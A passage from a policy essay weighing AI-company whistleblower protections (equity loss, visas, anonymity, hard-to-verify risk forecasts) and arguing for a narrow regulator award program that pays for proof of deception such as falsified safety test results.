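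Suppose dismissal would cost Dana $1 million in unvested shares as well as the $400,000 in pay from the earlier example. With a 50 percent risk of retaliation, her expected loss is $700,000. If she has documents and a 15 percent chance of an award, she breaks even only if the award is worth about $4.7 million to her today. Because her lawyer takes a third and she waits six years for the money, the award itself must be about $9.4 million. Even at the maximum rate of 30 percent, the regulator would have to collect about $31 million, or 31 times SB 53's largest penalty.

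Protecting her shares would be cheaper. If the law reliably restored them, her expected loss would fall by $500,000, about as much as she would gain from a 15 percent chance of an award worth $3.3 million today. The federal bill doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as lost pay. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that defines taking back equity as retaliation. I think this is the most useful small change to the bill, although Trevor Murray's 14-year case against UBS shows how unreliable a legal remedy can be.

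Some employees also need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States. No award could fully compensate a researcher whose family has to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues recommend letting such employees stay and work while their complaints are pending, because protection granted after an investigation would come too late.

#### Anonymity is weak

If only a few people saw a test result, a manager may easily guess who reported it. LawAI warns that companies could probably identify many internal whistleblowers under SB 53, especially if they open the anonymous channel only to the small group of covered employees. The law doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify whistleblowers.

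Small teams exist in finance too. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggested that regulators can protect insiders by also inspecting companies without a tip. Mandatory independent audits, which Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want for other reasons, would offer similar protection. A company facing regular audits couldn't assume that an employee's tip had prompted an awkward question.

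#### The danger may be a forecast

A regulator can check whether a bank's borrowers have stopped paying, but it is much harder to check a claim that an AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If an employee says 1 percent and her manager says 0.01 percent, the release will probably be harmless whoever is right, so a harmless release is almost no evidence for either estimate over the other.

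This matters more for payment than for protection. A court can decide whether Dana's belief was reasonable from the evidence she had when she spoke, as it does under Section 806. SB 53 makes this harder because she must judge whether the possible harm would exceed a fixed number of casualties. An award program pays only when a regulator proves a violation and collects money, so a reasonable belief is not enough.

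Many warnings from employees of AI companies, however, concern facts that a regulator can verify, such as whether the company ran a safety test and whether it reported the result accurately. These cases are much closer to accounting fraud.

### Should regulators pay AI whistleblowers?

Gitau and colleagues come closest to proposing payment. They suggest that whistleblowers who win retaliation cases could receive their unvested shares early, and compare the incentive to the SEC's awards. Unlike those awards, the shares would come from the company and wouldn't depend on a fine. But only whistleblowers who had suffered retaliation would receive them.

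The broader case for awards comes from research on finance and fraud against the government. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards brought more qui tam suits without making them weaker. Nyreröd and Spagnolo argue that rewards can draw out inside evidence that regulators would otherwise lack. This argument is especially strong for AI companies, because outsiders may not be able to test their most capable models. The SEC also pays people who don't work for the company they report, so an AI program could include the outside testers whom the federal bill leaves out.

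One argument against awards is that courts would probably judge disputed forecasts inaccurately, and Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo concluded that awards are not viable where courts judge claims inaccurately. In Zheng and Nan's model, large rewards can also lead managers to tell fewer people about defects. At an AI company, this could do real harm if safety staff lost access to information they need, though the company can't easily hide a defect from the people who test for it.

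Money is also probably not the main thing AI employees lack. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up nearly $2 million, and the 13 signatories of the open letter spoke with no prospect of an award. Their choices are weak evidence about colleagues who stayed silent, some of whom money might persuade to speak. But an award would not have given either group an agency that could act on a warning.

I think these arguments support a narrow program that pays employees for proof of deception, such as a falsified test result or a concealed incident. Employees who report only forecasts would be protected but not paid. The SEC already pays for proof of deception when it misleads investors. To cover lies told only to an AI regulator, a legislature would have to set fines well above California's and New York's or fund the awards from another source.
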